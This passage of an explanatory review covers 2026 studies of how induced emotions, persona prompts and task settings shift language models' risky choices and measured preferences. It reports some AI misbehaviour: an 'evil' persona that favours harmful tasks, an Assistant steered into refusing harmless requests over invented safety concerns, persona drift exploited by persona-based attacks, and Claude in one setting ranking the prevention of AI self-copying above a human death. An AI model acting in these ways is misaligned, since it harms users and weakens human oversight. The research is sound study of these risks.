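The main estimates come from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba that can write out its reasoning before answering. Without any emotional prompt or steering, it started choosing the gamble almost as soon as the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount.

| Measure | No induced emotion | Emotional prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling under fear | Follows average payoff | Almost none at any payoff tested | Less, but still responds to payoff |
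| Gambling under anger | Follows average payoff | More, even when the gamble is worth less than the sure amount | Somewhat more, but still responds to payoff |
| *ρ* under fear | About 1 | Below 1, with extreme and unstable estimates | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as steering gets stronger |
| *λ* under fear | About 1 | No estimate possible, because the model refused nearly every coin toss | Rises from about 1 to 1.5 as steering gets stronger |
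| Preference for known over unknown odds under sadness | Strong | Slightly stronger | Weaker |

The last row comes from an ambiguity task in which the model could bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or on one with an unspecified mixture of the two colours. In people, sadness makes unknown odds more acceptable. Steering had the same effect on Qwen3-4B, but prompting had the opposite effect.

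Whichever method Tak and colleagues used, fear reduced the model's gambling and anger increased it, as in people. The fear and anger prompts both told the model to pretend to be a person, so pretending alone can't explain why their effects were opposite. But the size of the prompts' effect was hard to control, and even a prompt for mild fear left gambling near zero.

The refusals in the first task are less extreme than they sound because the gambles' average payoffs were at most about 15% above the sure amount. A chooser with *ρ* = 0.7 would refuse all of them. The coin tosses are better evidence of an extreme shift. Some offered a $14 gain against a $5 loss, and a chooser who refuses even those must weigh losses at least 2.8 times as heavily as gains, compared with usual estimates of around 2 for people.

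Steering had a milder effect. A chooser with *ρ* = 0.95 prefers a chance of winning $100 to a sure $50 if the chance is above 52%, while one with *ρ* = 0.8 needs it to be above 57%. At the highest steering strengths, the model also became less responsive to payoffs, which looks more like disrupted choice than a change in preference.

The results do not show whether fear changed the value of money to the model or the weight it gave to the odds. Tak and colleagues report both a lower *ρ* and more pessimistic weighting. But in a choice between a sure amount and a single prize, their formulas make the options equally good when

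*β*(−ln *p*)^*α* = *ρ* ln(*G*/*S*)

Doubling *β* moves the switching point by the same amount as halving *ρ*. Researchers studying people have similar difficulty separating what people want from what they expect. Gambles with two different prizes could help distinguish the explanations.

Prompting and steering the model toward the same emotion did not always change its behavior in the same direction, so they may not produce the same state. Sadness made it give away more money under both methods. But when Tak and colleagues asked it to price small items such as mugs and notebooks, prompted disgust lowered its average buying price from the usual $7.89 to $4.82, while steered disgust raised it to $10.14.

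### Consistency and reasoning

Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotion made the models' choices less coherent, using four axioms of expected utility: transitivity, completeness, continuity and independence. A model violated completeness if it called two options incomparable or changed its answer when their order was swapped. To satisfy continuity, it had to switch from a sure amount to a gamble only once as the chance of the better prize rose. To satisfy independence, it had to keep its preference when the researchers mixed the same third gamble into both options.

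The score is the proportion of tests that a model passes. Emotional prompts and steering both lowered it modestly, and stronger emotion lowered it more. Tak and colleagues conclude that emotion partly disrupts a model's choices, but that the choices remain orderly enough to treat the emotional model as having a shifted utility function. In contrast, the students whom Isen and colleagues put in a mild good mood with candy were, if anything, more consistent than the other students.

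The drop in the scores is hard to interpret, though, because the continuity and independence tests instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. An emotional prompt may conflict with that instruction, and that conflict could explain some of the lost consistency.

Reasoning had a much clearer effect. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, and their gambling depended on the payoffs. Without reasoning, models often gambled at nearly the same rate whatever the gamble was worth. An emotional prompt could still raise or lower that rate, but it makes little sense to call this a change in risk aversion when the model barely responds to risk. Tak and colleagues therefore estimated preferences only for models that reasoned.

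Steering the reasoning but not the final answer shifted the choices by about as much as before. Much of the effect therefore probably comes through the reasoning text.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend to other models. Tak and colleagues repeated the risk experiments on a few more, including Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo3-7B. Like the smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-8B almost never gambled under prompted fear, but steering it towards sadness had erratic effects on its attitude to unknown odds. For Olmo3-7B, prompts sometimes shifted *ρ* more cleanly than steering did. All the choices were hypothetical, so the experiments measured stated preferences.

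### Anger in a repeated game

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, found much weaker effects with a subtler method. They asked each model to describe, in about 100 words, a scene that would make it feel a certain emotion, without naming the emotion. One angry scene was about a friend who lost a job to somebody who had contributed nothing. Before starting a game, the researchers inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own answer when asked how it was feeling. Three human readers identified the intended emotion in 95% of the 80 scenes they checked.

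The game was the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists introduced in 1994. The player draws cards from four decks. Two pay $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but the $100 decks also carry penalties so large that they lose money in the long run. Nobody tells the player which decks are which. The score is the number of draws from the $50 decks minus the number from the $100 decks, so moving one draw from a $100 deck to a $50 deck adds 2 points.

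Ho and colleagues tested four models with three kinds of agents, programs that decide what the model sees and does in each round. The first gave the model a list of past results, the second had it reason briefly before each draw, and the third had it keep notes on strategy. Each of the twelve combinations played 18 games, one per random seed, in each emotional condition.

Anger made no significant difference to the score over the first 40 rounds in any combination. Ho and colleagues ran 48 comparisons, including comparisons of scores for separate blocks of 20 rounds and of final profits. Two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

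The angry scene could still have a small effect. The score was lower after it in nine of the twelve combinations, and the average change was about −2 points, or one worse draw in 40. The experiment could easily have missed a change of that size. For the agents that kept notes, it could reliably detect only shifts of at least three or four draws in a block of 20.

Ho and colleagues then looked for narrower effects of anger and found several:

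- With the note-keeping agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad first 20 rounds when it had started from an angry scene. The other models showed a weaker pattern or none.
- With the agent that only listed past results, two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds. The differences were 0.85 and 0.87 standard deviations.
- With the same agent, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later.

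The 11-round difference has a p-value of 0.0003, which remains significant after correcting for testing twelve combinations. The other effects need to be replicated, because Ho and colleagues looked for them after finding no general pattern. None reliably led to better or worse choices later in the game.

### Emotional wording and reported feelings

An emotional sentence from the user affects a model's accuracy even less. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short sentence such as "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" before questions from six standard tests. On school mathematics problems, none of the six emotions changed the accuracy of DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3 by more than half a percentage point. The largest drop was for GPT-OSS, from 94.7% to 92.9% after an angry sentence. Rewording the problem lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and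 7.8 points. Emotional sentences made more difference on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped or hurt consistently.

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so these results cannot reveal a change in preferences. A model that had become more averse to losing money could still multiply correctly. The results do count against the idea that emotional wording generally disrupts a model's reasoning.

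Asking a model about its feelings is also a poor way to predict its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models, without inducing any emotion, to rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums on a scale from −50 to +50. They also had models choose between gambles and sure amounts. When the models rated one outcome at a time, nearly all of them rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

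In two models that Marks and Vollberg studied more closely, the ratings depended heavily on context. When each outcome had its own prompt, the ratings barely grew with the amount of money, and the exponent corresponding to *ρ* was about 0.16 to 0.20. When all the outcomes were in one prompt, the exponent was 0.87 to 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the amount.

In the nine models whose choices were analysed, *λ* ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. Qwen3-4B's lack of loss aversion is therefore fairly typical of language models, and steering it towards fear raised its *λ* only to the upper end of their normal range. The models' ratings of their own feelings did not reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did.

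This makes a common check in emotion experiments less informative. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a questionnaire to confirm that their anxious texts had worked, and Ho and colleagues had models rate the emotion in their scenes. These checks show that a model recognises an emotion or can report one, but not that the emotion will affect its decisions. In the Iowa Gambling Task, emotion mostly had no effect on decisions.

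### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how openly they presented the emotion and whose emotion it was. Tak and colleagues named the emotion and told the model to pretend to feel it. Ho and colleagues only implied that the model felt the emotion, and Zhao and colleagues attributed it to the user. Only the prompts in *Sparks of Rationality* told the model to let the emotion show.

The tasks also differed in how much they left to preference. A choice between $50 and a 60% chance of $100 has no correct answer, and Tak and colleagues gave the model no goal in that task. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the instructions are to finish with as many points as possible, and two of the decks are better for that. The task also has many rounds. By round 40, the model has seen dozens of wins and penalties since reading a single paragraph about an unfair dismissal, and those results are a much better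 guide to the next draw than the paragraph is.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Ho and colleagues included a version of Qwen3-4B, the model behind Tak and colleagues' main results. But Ho and colleagues used the version that answers without an extended reasoning stage. Reasoning may give a named emotion more influence, because the model can infer what a frightened person would choose and then choose the same. None of these studies gave the same model a named emotion and an implied one before the same gamble, with and without reasoning, so nobody yet knows how much each difference contributes.

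The same emotional text can affect different models in opposite ways. In the bachelor's thesis *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions*, Onen (2026) placed emotional stories before 616 dilemmas and compared the values that three models endorsed with the actions they picked. Joyful stories raised the agreement score between stated values and actions by 0.09 for Llama 3.3 and lowered it by 0.19 for Qwen 2.5. Averaging over several models can hide such opposite reactions, as can averaging over several moods.

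### In a mood or following an instruction

Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a fear prompt and offered it a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model began its written reasoning by noting that "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear". It then considered what such a person would choose and settled on the $100. The model was playing a part as instructed, so its choice is weak evidence about what it would prefer in any other setting.

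In another, more revealing example, Qwen3-4B had to say which of two actions was morally better. One was certain to save one life, and the other had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second action saves more people however the gamble turns out, so no amount of risk aversion could justify rejecting it. Under the fear prompt, the model correctly calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, then chose to save one, on the grounds that a fearful person would want certainty. It was applying a theory of how fear affects people to a case where the gamble could not turn out worse than the certain option.

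Steering gives the model no instruction to follow, so it resembles an incidental mood more closely. When steered towards fear on the question about $100 and $105, Qwen3-8B wrote, "First, I'm shaking. Wait, no, that's not right." But it misread the question as asking which option was worse, and kept repeating the instructions before picking the $100. The steering here was strong, and the result looks as much like confusion as like fear. The steering direction came from examples of emotional writing, so adding it may only make the model write like a frightened person, and the choice may then follow from the writing.

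Knowing what the experimenter wants does not rule out a real mood. People who recall a frightening memory in a laboratory know what the exercise is for, and their feelings can still change. Tak and colleagues point out that emotions affect people's judgments more when their cause is not obvious. An implied emotion should therefore shift a model's choices at least as much as a named one if the model is in something like a mood, but less if it is following an instruction. So far, named emotions have produced large effects and scenes that imply one have produced small effects. This favours instruction-following, although the experiments also used different tasks.

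## Persona prompts

Like Tak and colleagues' fear prompts, a *persona prompt* gives a model a role, telling it to answer as a described character or kind of person, such as a cautious accountant or a ruthless negotiator. Unlike a mood, which changes how the same person chooses, a persona prompt may replace the chooser with a different one.

### A change of chooser

Suppose Maria acts in a play as a miser who refuses to lend a neighbour money. The audience wouldn't conclude that she has become less generous, because the choice belongs to the character. If she turns down a real neighbour after a bad day at work, she is making the choice herself, and her mood may explain it.

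*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models in similar terms. In this account, a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to. A persona prompt makes the model simulate a different character. The comparison with Maria is imperfect because she still has her own preferences when the play is over, while the Assistant may be just another character, with nobody behind it who prefers anything.

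Philosophers have not settled what in a language model would count as the chooser. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a model, if any, we should regard as a mind. They find three answers most promising. Two tie the mind to a persona, so telling a model to be a miser would create a new chooser. The third ties it to a "virtual instance", roughly the connected processing that runs through one conversation. A single instance could take on several personas in turn, so on this view a persona would be more like a mood.

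Experiments can measure how much a model's preferences change with the persona and how much of the internal mechanism behind them stays the same, but they can't show which of these views is right.

### Six personas and their preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests that models tend to refuse. They had a language model choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to its choices under each persona.

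Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With no persona prompt, it acts as the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues tested a larger set of persona prompts on 500 tasks and kept six that produced clearly different preferences. For each persona, the table lists one of the top three tasks and one of the bottom three.

| Persona | How the prompt describes it | Among its favourite tasks | Among its least favourite |
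|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | No prompt | A comic story set in a television series | How to bribe employees to leak information |
| Aura | An AI that believes it has experiences | "Can stagnation be good?" | A table of five AI companies |
| Mathematician | Loves proofs, has no patience for creative writing | Two colliding steel balls | A scene for a romantic comedy |
| Strategist | Wants influence, despises servile work | A puzzle about choosing between two boxes | A plan for starting a healthy diet |
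| Contrarian | Wants the task nobody else would pick | A one-inch cube spinning at 8 billion rpm | Three tips for staying organised |
| Slacker | Hates effort | True or false: sharks are mammals | How to hijack accounts after a data breach |
| Evil | Enjoys cruelty, is disgusted by constructive work | Fictional documents and personal messages | Three types of renewable energy |

The highest correlation between any two personas' utilities was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so it had a slight tendency to like what the Assistant disliked. Adding a prompt doesn't by itself change the utilities this much. When Gilg and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant" as the persona prompt, the utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from no prompt.

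Most of these results are unsurprising, because the prompts describe what each character likes. But the slacker's three least favourite tasks were all harmful requests, like the Assistant's, even though its prompt doesn't mention harm. A persona prompt may therefore replace only the preferences it describes and leave some of the Assistant's other preferences unchanged.

### One probe for several personas

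Gilg and colleagues then looked for internal activity that corresponds to these preferences. They trained a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Gilg and colleagues chose *w* and *b* to fit the Assistant's utilities on 4,000 tasks. On tasks not used in the fitting, the predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, which the researchers call the *preference vector*.

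They next applied the probe, unchanged, to the activations that the same tasks produced under the other personas. Its predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243. The Assistant's own utilities correlate with the evil persona's at −0.146, and a probe that could detect only what the Assistant likes should do about as badly.

The same weights can give different predictions because the persona changes the activations. Suppose one part of the model's activity is high whenever the current persona likes a task. Under the Assistant, it would be high for a recipe request and low for a ransomware request, and under the evil persona it would be the reverse. A probe trained on the Assistant to read this activity would also work, at least partly, on the evil persona.

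A correlation of 0.243 is still low, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The pattern across personas is stronger evidence. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44.

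They also tested whether the evil persona would make the probe score harmful tasks above benign ones. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, wrote a reply that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of each reply. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones under the Assistant persona and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona.

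The words of the evil prompt might have caused this reversal without changing how the model valued the tasks. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a separate model that only turns text into numbers representing its content. That probe scored harmful tasks lower under both the Assistant (−3.23) and the evil persona (−1.01). But the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the request, and in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

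### Steering every persona with one direction

A probe can detect activity that has no effect on the model's choices. To test for an effect, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other task. At the strongest setting, this changed the activations by only 6% of their typical size.

Across the six personas, the model on average chose a task about 95% of the time when steered towards it and about 5% when steered away. Steering moved each persona's choices by at least 81 percentage points. The steering vector came from the Assistant alone, so it must act on something the other personas also use when they choose.

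The vector's effect on behaviour depends on the persona, however. When the model answered open-ended questions as the evil persona, steering raised its average rating for evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. When it answered as the Assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The vector seems to represent something like "good by the current persona's standards" rather than a fixed set of values.

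Several other results limit this conclusion:

- Steering barely worked on Qwen 3.5 122B, where it moved choices by about 6 percentage points, although the probe predicted that model's utilities better than Gemma's.
- Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist, changing its weights instead of its prompt. The Assistant's probe then failed to predict its preferences (a correlation of −0.10).
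- When they removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them.

The last result means the vector can control Gemma's choices but is not necessary for them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions, so it can still choose without this vector.

### Is there one chooser behind the personas?

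If personas share some of the mechanisms for valuing tasks, a single agent with fixed preferences might be using those mechanisms behind every persona. AI researchers sometimes call this hidden agent the "Shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and think of the personas as its masks. If such an agent existed and resembled the Assistant, a probe trained on one persona and tested on another should err towards the Assistant's preferences.

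Gilg and colleagues found no such pull. In 28 of the 30 pairings of training and tested personas that excluded the Assistant, the probe's predictions resembled the training persona's preferences more than the Assistant's. After they removed the influence of both personas in the pairing, what remained most resembled the mathematician's preferences, with those of the Assistant, Aura and the strategist close behind. They conclude that they have no evidence for a set of preferences common to all personas. But this test could only detect a hidden agent whose preferences resembled those of one of the seven personas.

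The findings are consistent with personas valuing different things but partly sharing the means of representing value. Two people can likewise use the same kind of brain circuitry to want opposite things. Changing the persona may therefore change who is choosing, but the findings don't show that it does, since a single person in two moods would also use the same circuitry.

### The prompt-compliance objection

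The preference vector might not represent preferences at all. The evil prompt specifies which tasks the model should favour, so the probe could be detecting how well a task fits the instructions, and steering could be making the model follow those instructions more closely.

Gilg and colleagues argue that their vector doesn't just represent obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, steering towards either task should push the evil persona towards the harmful one, but the persona picked the benign task when they steered towards that. The probe also transferred between versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose character came from fine-tuning, with no persona prompt to obey. They also steered the Assistant, which has no persona prompt either. At one extreme it refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns, and at the other it turned away work as beneath it, neither of which is obedience.

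Another experiment used prompts that set up conflicting preferences. For example, one prompt expressed love for mathematics and boredom with cheese, and was followed by a mathematics problem about cheese. Although the prompt didn't establish which preference should take priority, the probe's scores still had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's choices.

These replies make simple obedience an unlikely explanation, but they count less against the idea that the vector marks a task as the one to do, for whatever reason. Adding such a mark to a benign task would make the evil persona choose it too. Gilg and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is in the context.

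Even if the vector does represent value, it may represent only how much a character the model is playing would value the tasks, much as an actor can work out what a miser would want without wanting it himself.

### Rich and poor gamblers

Persona prompts can also change choices by describing the character's circumstances. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play three simulated slot machines as a rich, a middle-income or a poor person. The model could bet or stop in each round, for up to 50 rounds, and a win paid double the bet. Bets won half the time on one machine and 35% of the time on another, while on the third the chance of winning rose after each loss. The model did not know the odds. Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine.

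| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

The count includes the round in which the model stopped, so the rich persona usually left without betting. At least half of the poor persona's sessions reached the 50-round limit, and they would presumably have lasted longer without the limit.

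Dubedy relates the pattern to *prospect theory*, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses. The poor persona might start below its reference point and therefore seek risk. Dubedy also considers a simpler explanation, that the model was completing a stereotype of how poor people gamble, and notes that the data can't easily separate the two.

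A more basic problem is that the prompts changed both the goal and the balance. One persona was instructed to avoid unnecessary risk and another to take calculated risks, so part of the difference comes from the model following instructions. Dubedy correctly replies that the prompts did not specify how long to play, but an instruction can cause a behaviour without specifying its details.

The balance is also information about the character's circumstances, and even a person with stable tastes would take it into account. Suppose somebody needs $100 for rent tonight and cares about nothing else, so $100 or more has a utility of 1 and anything less has a utility of 0. With $50, betting everything at even odds gives a 50% chance of paying the rent, while refusing gives none. With $10,000, the rent is already safe and a bet can't help. The same utility function therefore leads this person to bet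 with $50 and refuse with $10,000.

The gap between 37.4 and 1.1 rounds therefore doesn't show that the persona changed the model's taste for risk. An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the goal and the balance independently.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user. The models were willing to pay more for features such as a harbour view when the user was on a business trip, and less when the user was a student on a budget. But in the business prompt, the company was paying for everything, which is a good reason for anyone to care less about the price.

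### Personas against other ways of changing choices

Persona prompts do not always have large effects. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared persona prompts with two other methods in a *dictator game*. Player A divides a sum of money and Player B cannot reduce A's share, so a purely selfish A gives nothing. Most of the models tested offered close to half, but Gemma 3 27B consistently offered nothing.

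Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a collection of fictional Americans published by the chip company NVIDIA. One was a married secretary in her fifties with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. Each model answered about 25,000 times, and the researchers calculated how much of the variation in its offers depended on which persona it had. The share was between 1% and 6% for six of the seven models and 65% for Gemma 3.

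The other methods had larger and more consistent effects in this game. *Reframing* kept the payoffs but presented the problem differently, for example as a currency trader offering a discount to an institutional buyer. Offers generally moved towards zero, and Meta's two Llama 4 models offered nothing. Cook and colleagues also used *control vectors*, a form of steering, which they made from the difference between a model's activations when it was told to be fair and when it was told to be self-interested. Adding these vectors could move offers towards half or towards zero, and at extreme strengths it made even Gemma 3 share.

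The conclusion that personas are the weaker method needs two qualifications. The figure behind it compares personas only with each other, so it misses any shift they all share. Gemma 3, for example, offered nothing without a persona but some money with one. The biographies also contain little about sharing money. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it still offered 45%, but explained the offer in an accountant's language.

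Personas have clearer effects when the prompt states the relevant values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They then inferred each model's preferences from its play in three cooperation games, using a method that allows for mistakes and short-sighted planning. The inferred preferences broadly matched the stated priorities, though the match varied with the model and the game.

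A model's role in a decision can affect its choice more than a biography in the prompt does. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Mistral Small 3.2 advised Player A to offer about 6% of the money. When it was assigned the role of Player A in an otherwise identical prompt, it offered about 51%.

None of the three methods worked as reliably in a second task, a job search in which the model had to accept a wage or wait for a better offer. Personas explained at most about 6% of the variation, and only 1% in Gemma 3. Control vectors changed the patience of Microsoft's Phi 4 but not of Gemma 3. Reframing still affected most models, but in different directions.

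Gilg and colleagues' main results also come from Gemma 3 27B. It was by far the most responsive model to personas in the dictator game, so it may also be atypical in how it represents personas' preferences. The failure to steer Qwen 3.5 122B is another reason for caution.

### How stable the Assistant is

If each persona has its own preferences, it matters whether a model keeps the Assistant persona when nobody asks for another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded three open models' activations as they played 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for the Assistant, which gave them a direction along which to measure how Assistant-like a model's current state is.

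They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, which suggests that the models were responding to what they had just read more than drifting steadily away. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Preventing the activations from moving too far along this direction cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, without making the models less capable.

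Models can drift from the Assistant persona even during coding. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of real coding sessions, some with over a thousand user turns, and asked the model an unrelated question at various points. A model that denied having preferences in a fresh chat might name Python as its favourite language. The researchers rated how Assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, the rating was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length. A short reminder of the Assistant's role restored the usual answers in nearly all the models they measured.

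Naming a favourite language is weak evidence of a new preference, though, because the model may have favoured Python all along and only become more likely to name it. Neither study fitted utilities before and after the drift, so nobody yet knows whether a model that sounds less like the Assistant also chooses differently.

Prompted personas can also fade. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas became less hostile over 100 turns and cold ones became warmer, as each model moved back towards its usual manner. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that a persona stays stable while its description remains in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. If software drops that prompt when it resumes a session, whether the persona lasts depends on the conversation that follows.

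## The task the model is doing and the person asking

Most people who use a language model give it a task without assigning it a persona. They ask for a news article, an essay or a script, and the model has to make choices as it writes, such as which of two countries to recommend. If its preferences are stable, those choices should depend little on the kind of text.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this with five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made about 250,000 choices between two options, divided evenly among five task settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog (video diary) script, and a neutral setting with no task beyond the question.

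In the Reddit setting, the prompt had a line before the two options saying that the model was writing a Reddit post, and a line after them with an instruction to write the post and state which option it preferred. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) before giving its choice on a separate line, and it was not allowed to refuse or to call the options equal. In the neutral setting, the model received only an instruction to compare the options and choose.

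The settings differ in whose voice the model writes in, as well as in genre. A vlog script is in the first person, so the model has to write as the user who will deliver it. This makes the vlog setting close to a persona prompt, although Trhlik and colleagues preferred tasks to personas because a task does not change who the model should act as.

### Country rankings

An earlier study by Francisco Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions about places and concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North, a group of mostly richer countries. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the exercise on a smaller scale, with 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were about matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, have answers you can look up.

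Each of the 300 statistical tests compared one model's choices on one question in two settings. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also measured the effect of rewording the two added lines and of changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Tests | Significant |
|---|---|---|
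| Task setting | 60 | 22 (37%) |
| Wording of the added lines | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) |

The temperature result is what chance alone would produce at the 5% level, and three out of 30 is also hard to distinguish from chance. A second test, which compared each country's rank, did detect an effect of wording, with significant changes in 8.9% of comparisons between wordings and 35.6% of comparisons between task settings. Changing the task clearly matters more than these mild rewordings, such as "composing" a post instead of "writing" one, but a bolder rewording might have a larger effect.

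Relative to its own average across settings, every model favoured the Global North more in the neutral setting and the Global South more in the vlog. On the questions of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked northern countries an average of 2.7 places above southern ones in the neutral setting, but only 0.7 places above in the vlog. On democracy and life expectancy, its gap was the same in all five settings. Random noise would be unlikely to shift five models, from developers in three countries, in the same direction.

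Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with 33 significant tests out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences, since a model can be consistent within each setting and still rank things differently in another. Part of the difference may also come from the test, because steadier answers make a shift easier to detect, and in four of the five settings Claude's choices changed less often than Llama's when the options swapped places.

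### Fifty outcomes in five settings

The second experiment used 50 outcomes based on those of Mazeika and colleagues, from receiving $1 to a nuclear war. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each setting. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each setting, which can reveal preference reversals that pooling the settings would hide.

The broad order held. The average rank correlation between two settings was 0.96, and all models put nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom in every setting. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. Both figures can be true because of how the rank correlation works:

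*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of outcomes and *d* is the number of places an outcome moves. If all 50 outcomes moved three places, *ρ* would still be 0.98. The actual shifts averaged 2.5 places. The 60.8% figure covers all ten pairs of the five settings, so each outcome had ten chances to move. In a single comparison between two settings, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly.

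| Group of outcomes | Average shift, in places out of 50 | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life, by region | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's self-preservation | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power and autonomy of AI systems | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues think that preferences move most where there is least objective basis for them. A simpler explanation is that the outcomes are unevenly spaced. Each of the 14 outcomes about human life is either one death averted or one healthy year of life added in one of seven regions. These outcomes are close in value, so a small shift can reorder many of them. The world events range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and only a huge shift could reorder those. The researchers acknowledge the uneven spacing but did not adjust for it.

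The warning about self-preservation also needs some care, because that group has only four outcomes. Swapping two adjacent ones lowers the rank correlation within the group from 1 to 0.8. In three of the five models, the order of the four outcomes never changed.

Some of the changes would still matter to anyone checking a model's safety. In the school-essay setting, for six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one human death. It did so for two regions in the vlog setting and for none in the other three settings. An evaluator who used only one setting could report any of these results as Claude's view.

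### Why the neutral prompt is also a setting

Even when a model is asked a bare question, it has to answer in some style and for some kind of reader, and its training has given it habits for doing so. The bare question is therefore one context among several, not a context-free measurement from which the other settings depart.

The neutral setting's rankings were among the furthest from those of the other settings, although they should have been the closest if it were an average of them. Outcomes moved by about 2.7 places on average between the neutral setting and another one. The same average was 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for each of the remaining three settings.

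In the neutral setting, the models' written reasoning about countries was formal, used vocabulary close to that of the news articles, and contained more hedging words such as "perhaps" than in any other setting. The models usually waited until the final third of the text to name a winner, whereas in news articles they tended to name one about halfway through.

Utilities fitted to questions asked without context, including those of Mazeika and colleagues, therefore describe a model in only one setting. Kerche and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

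### How much exchange rates moved

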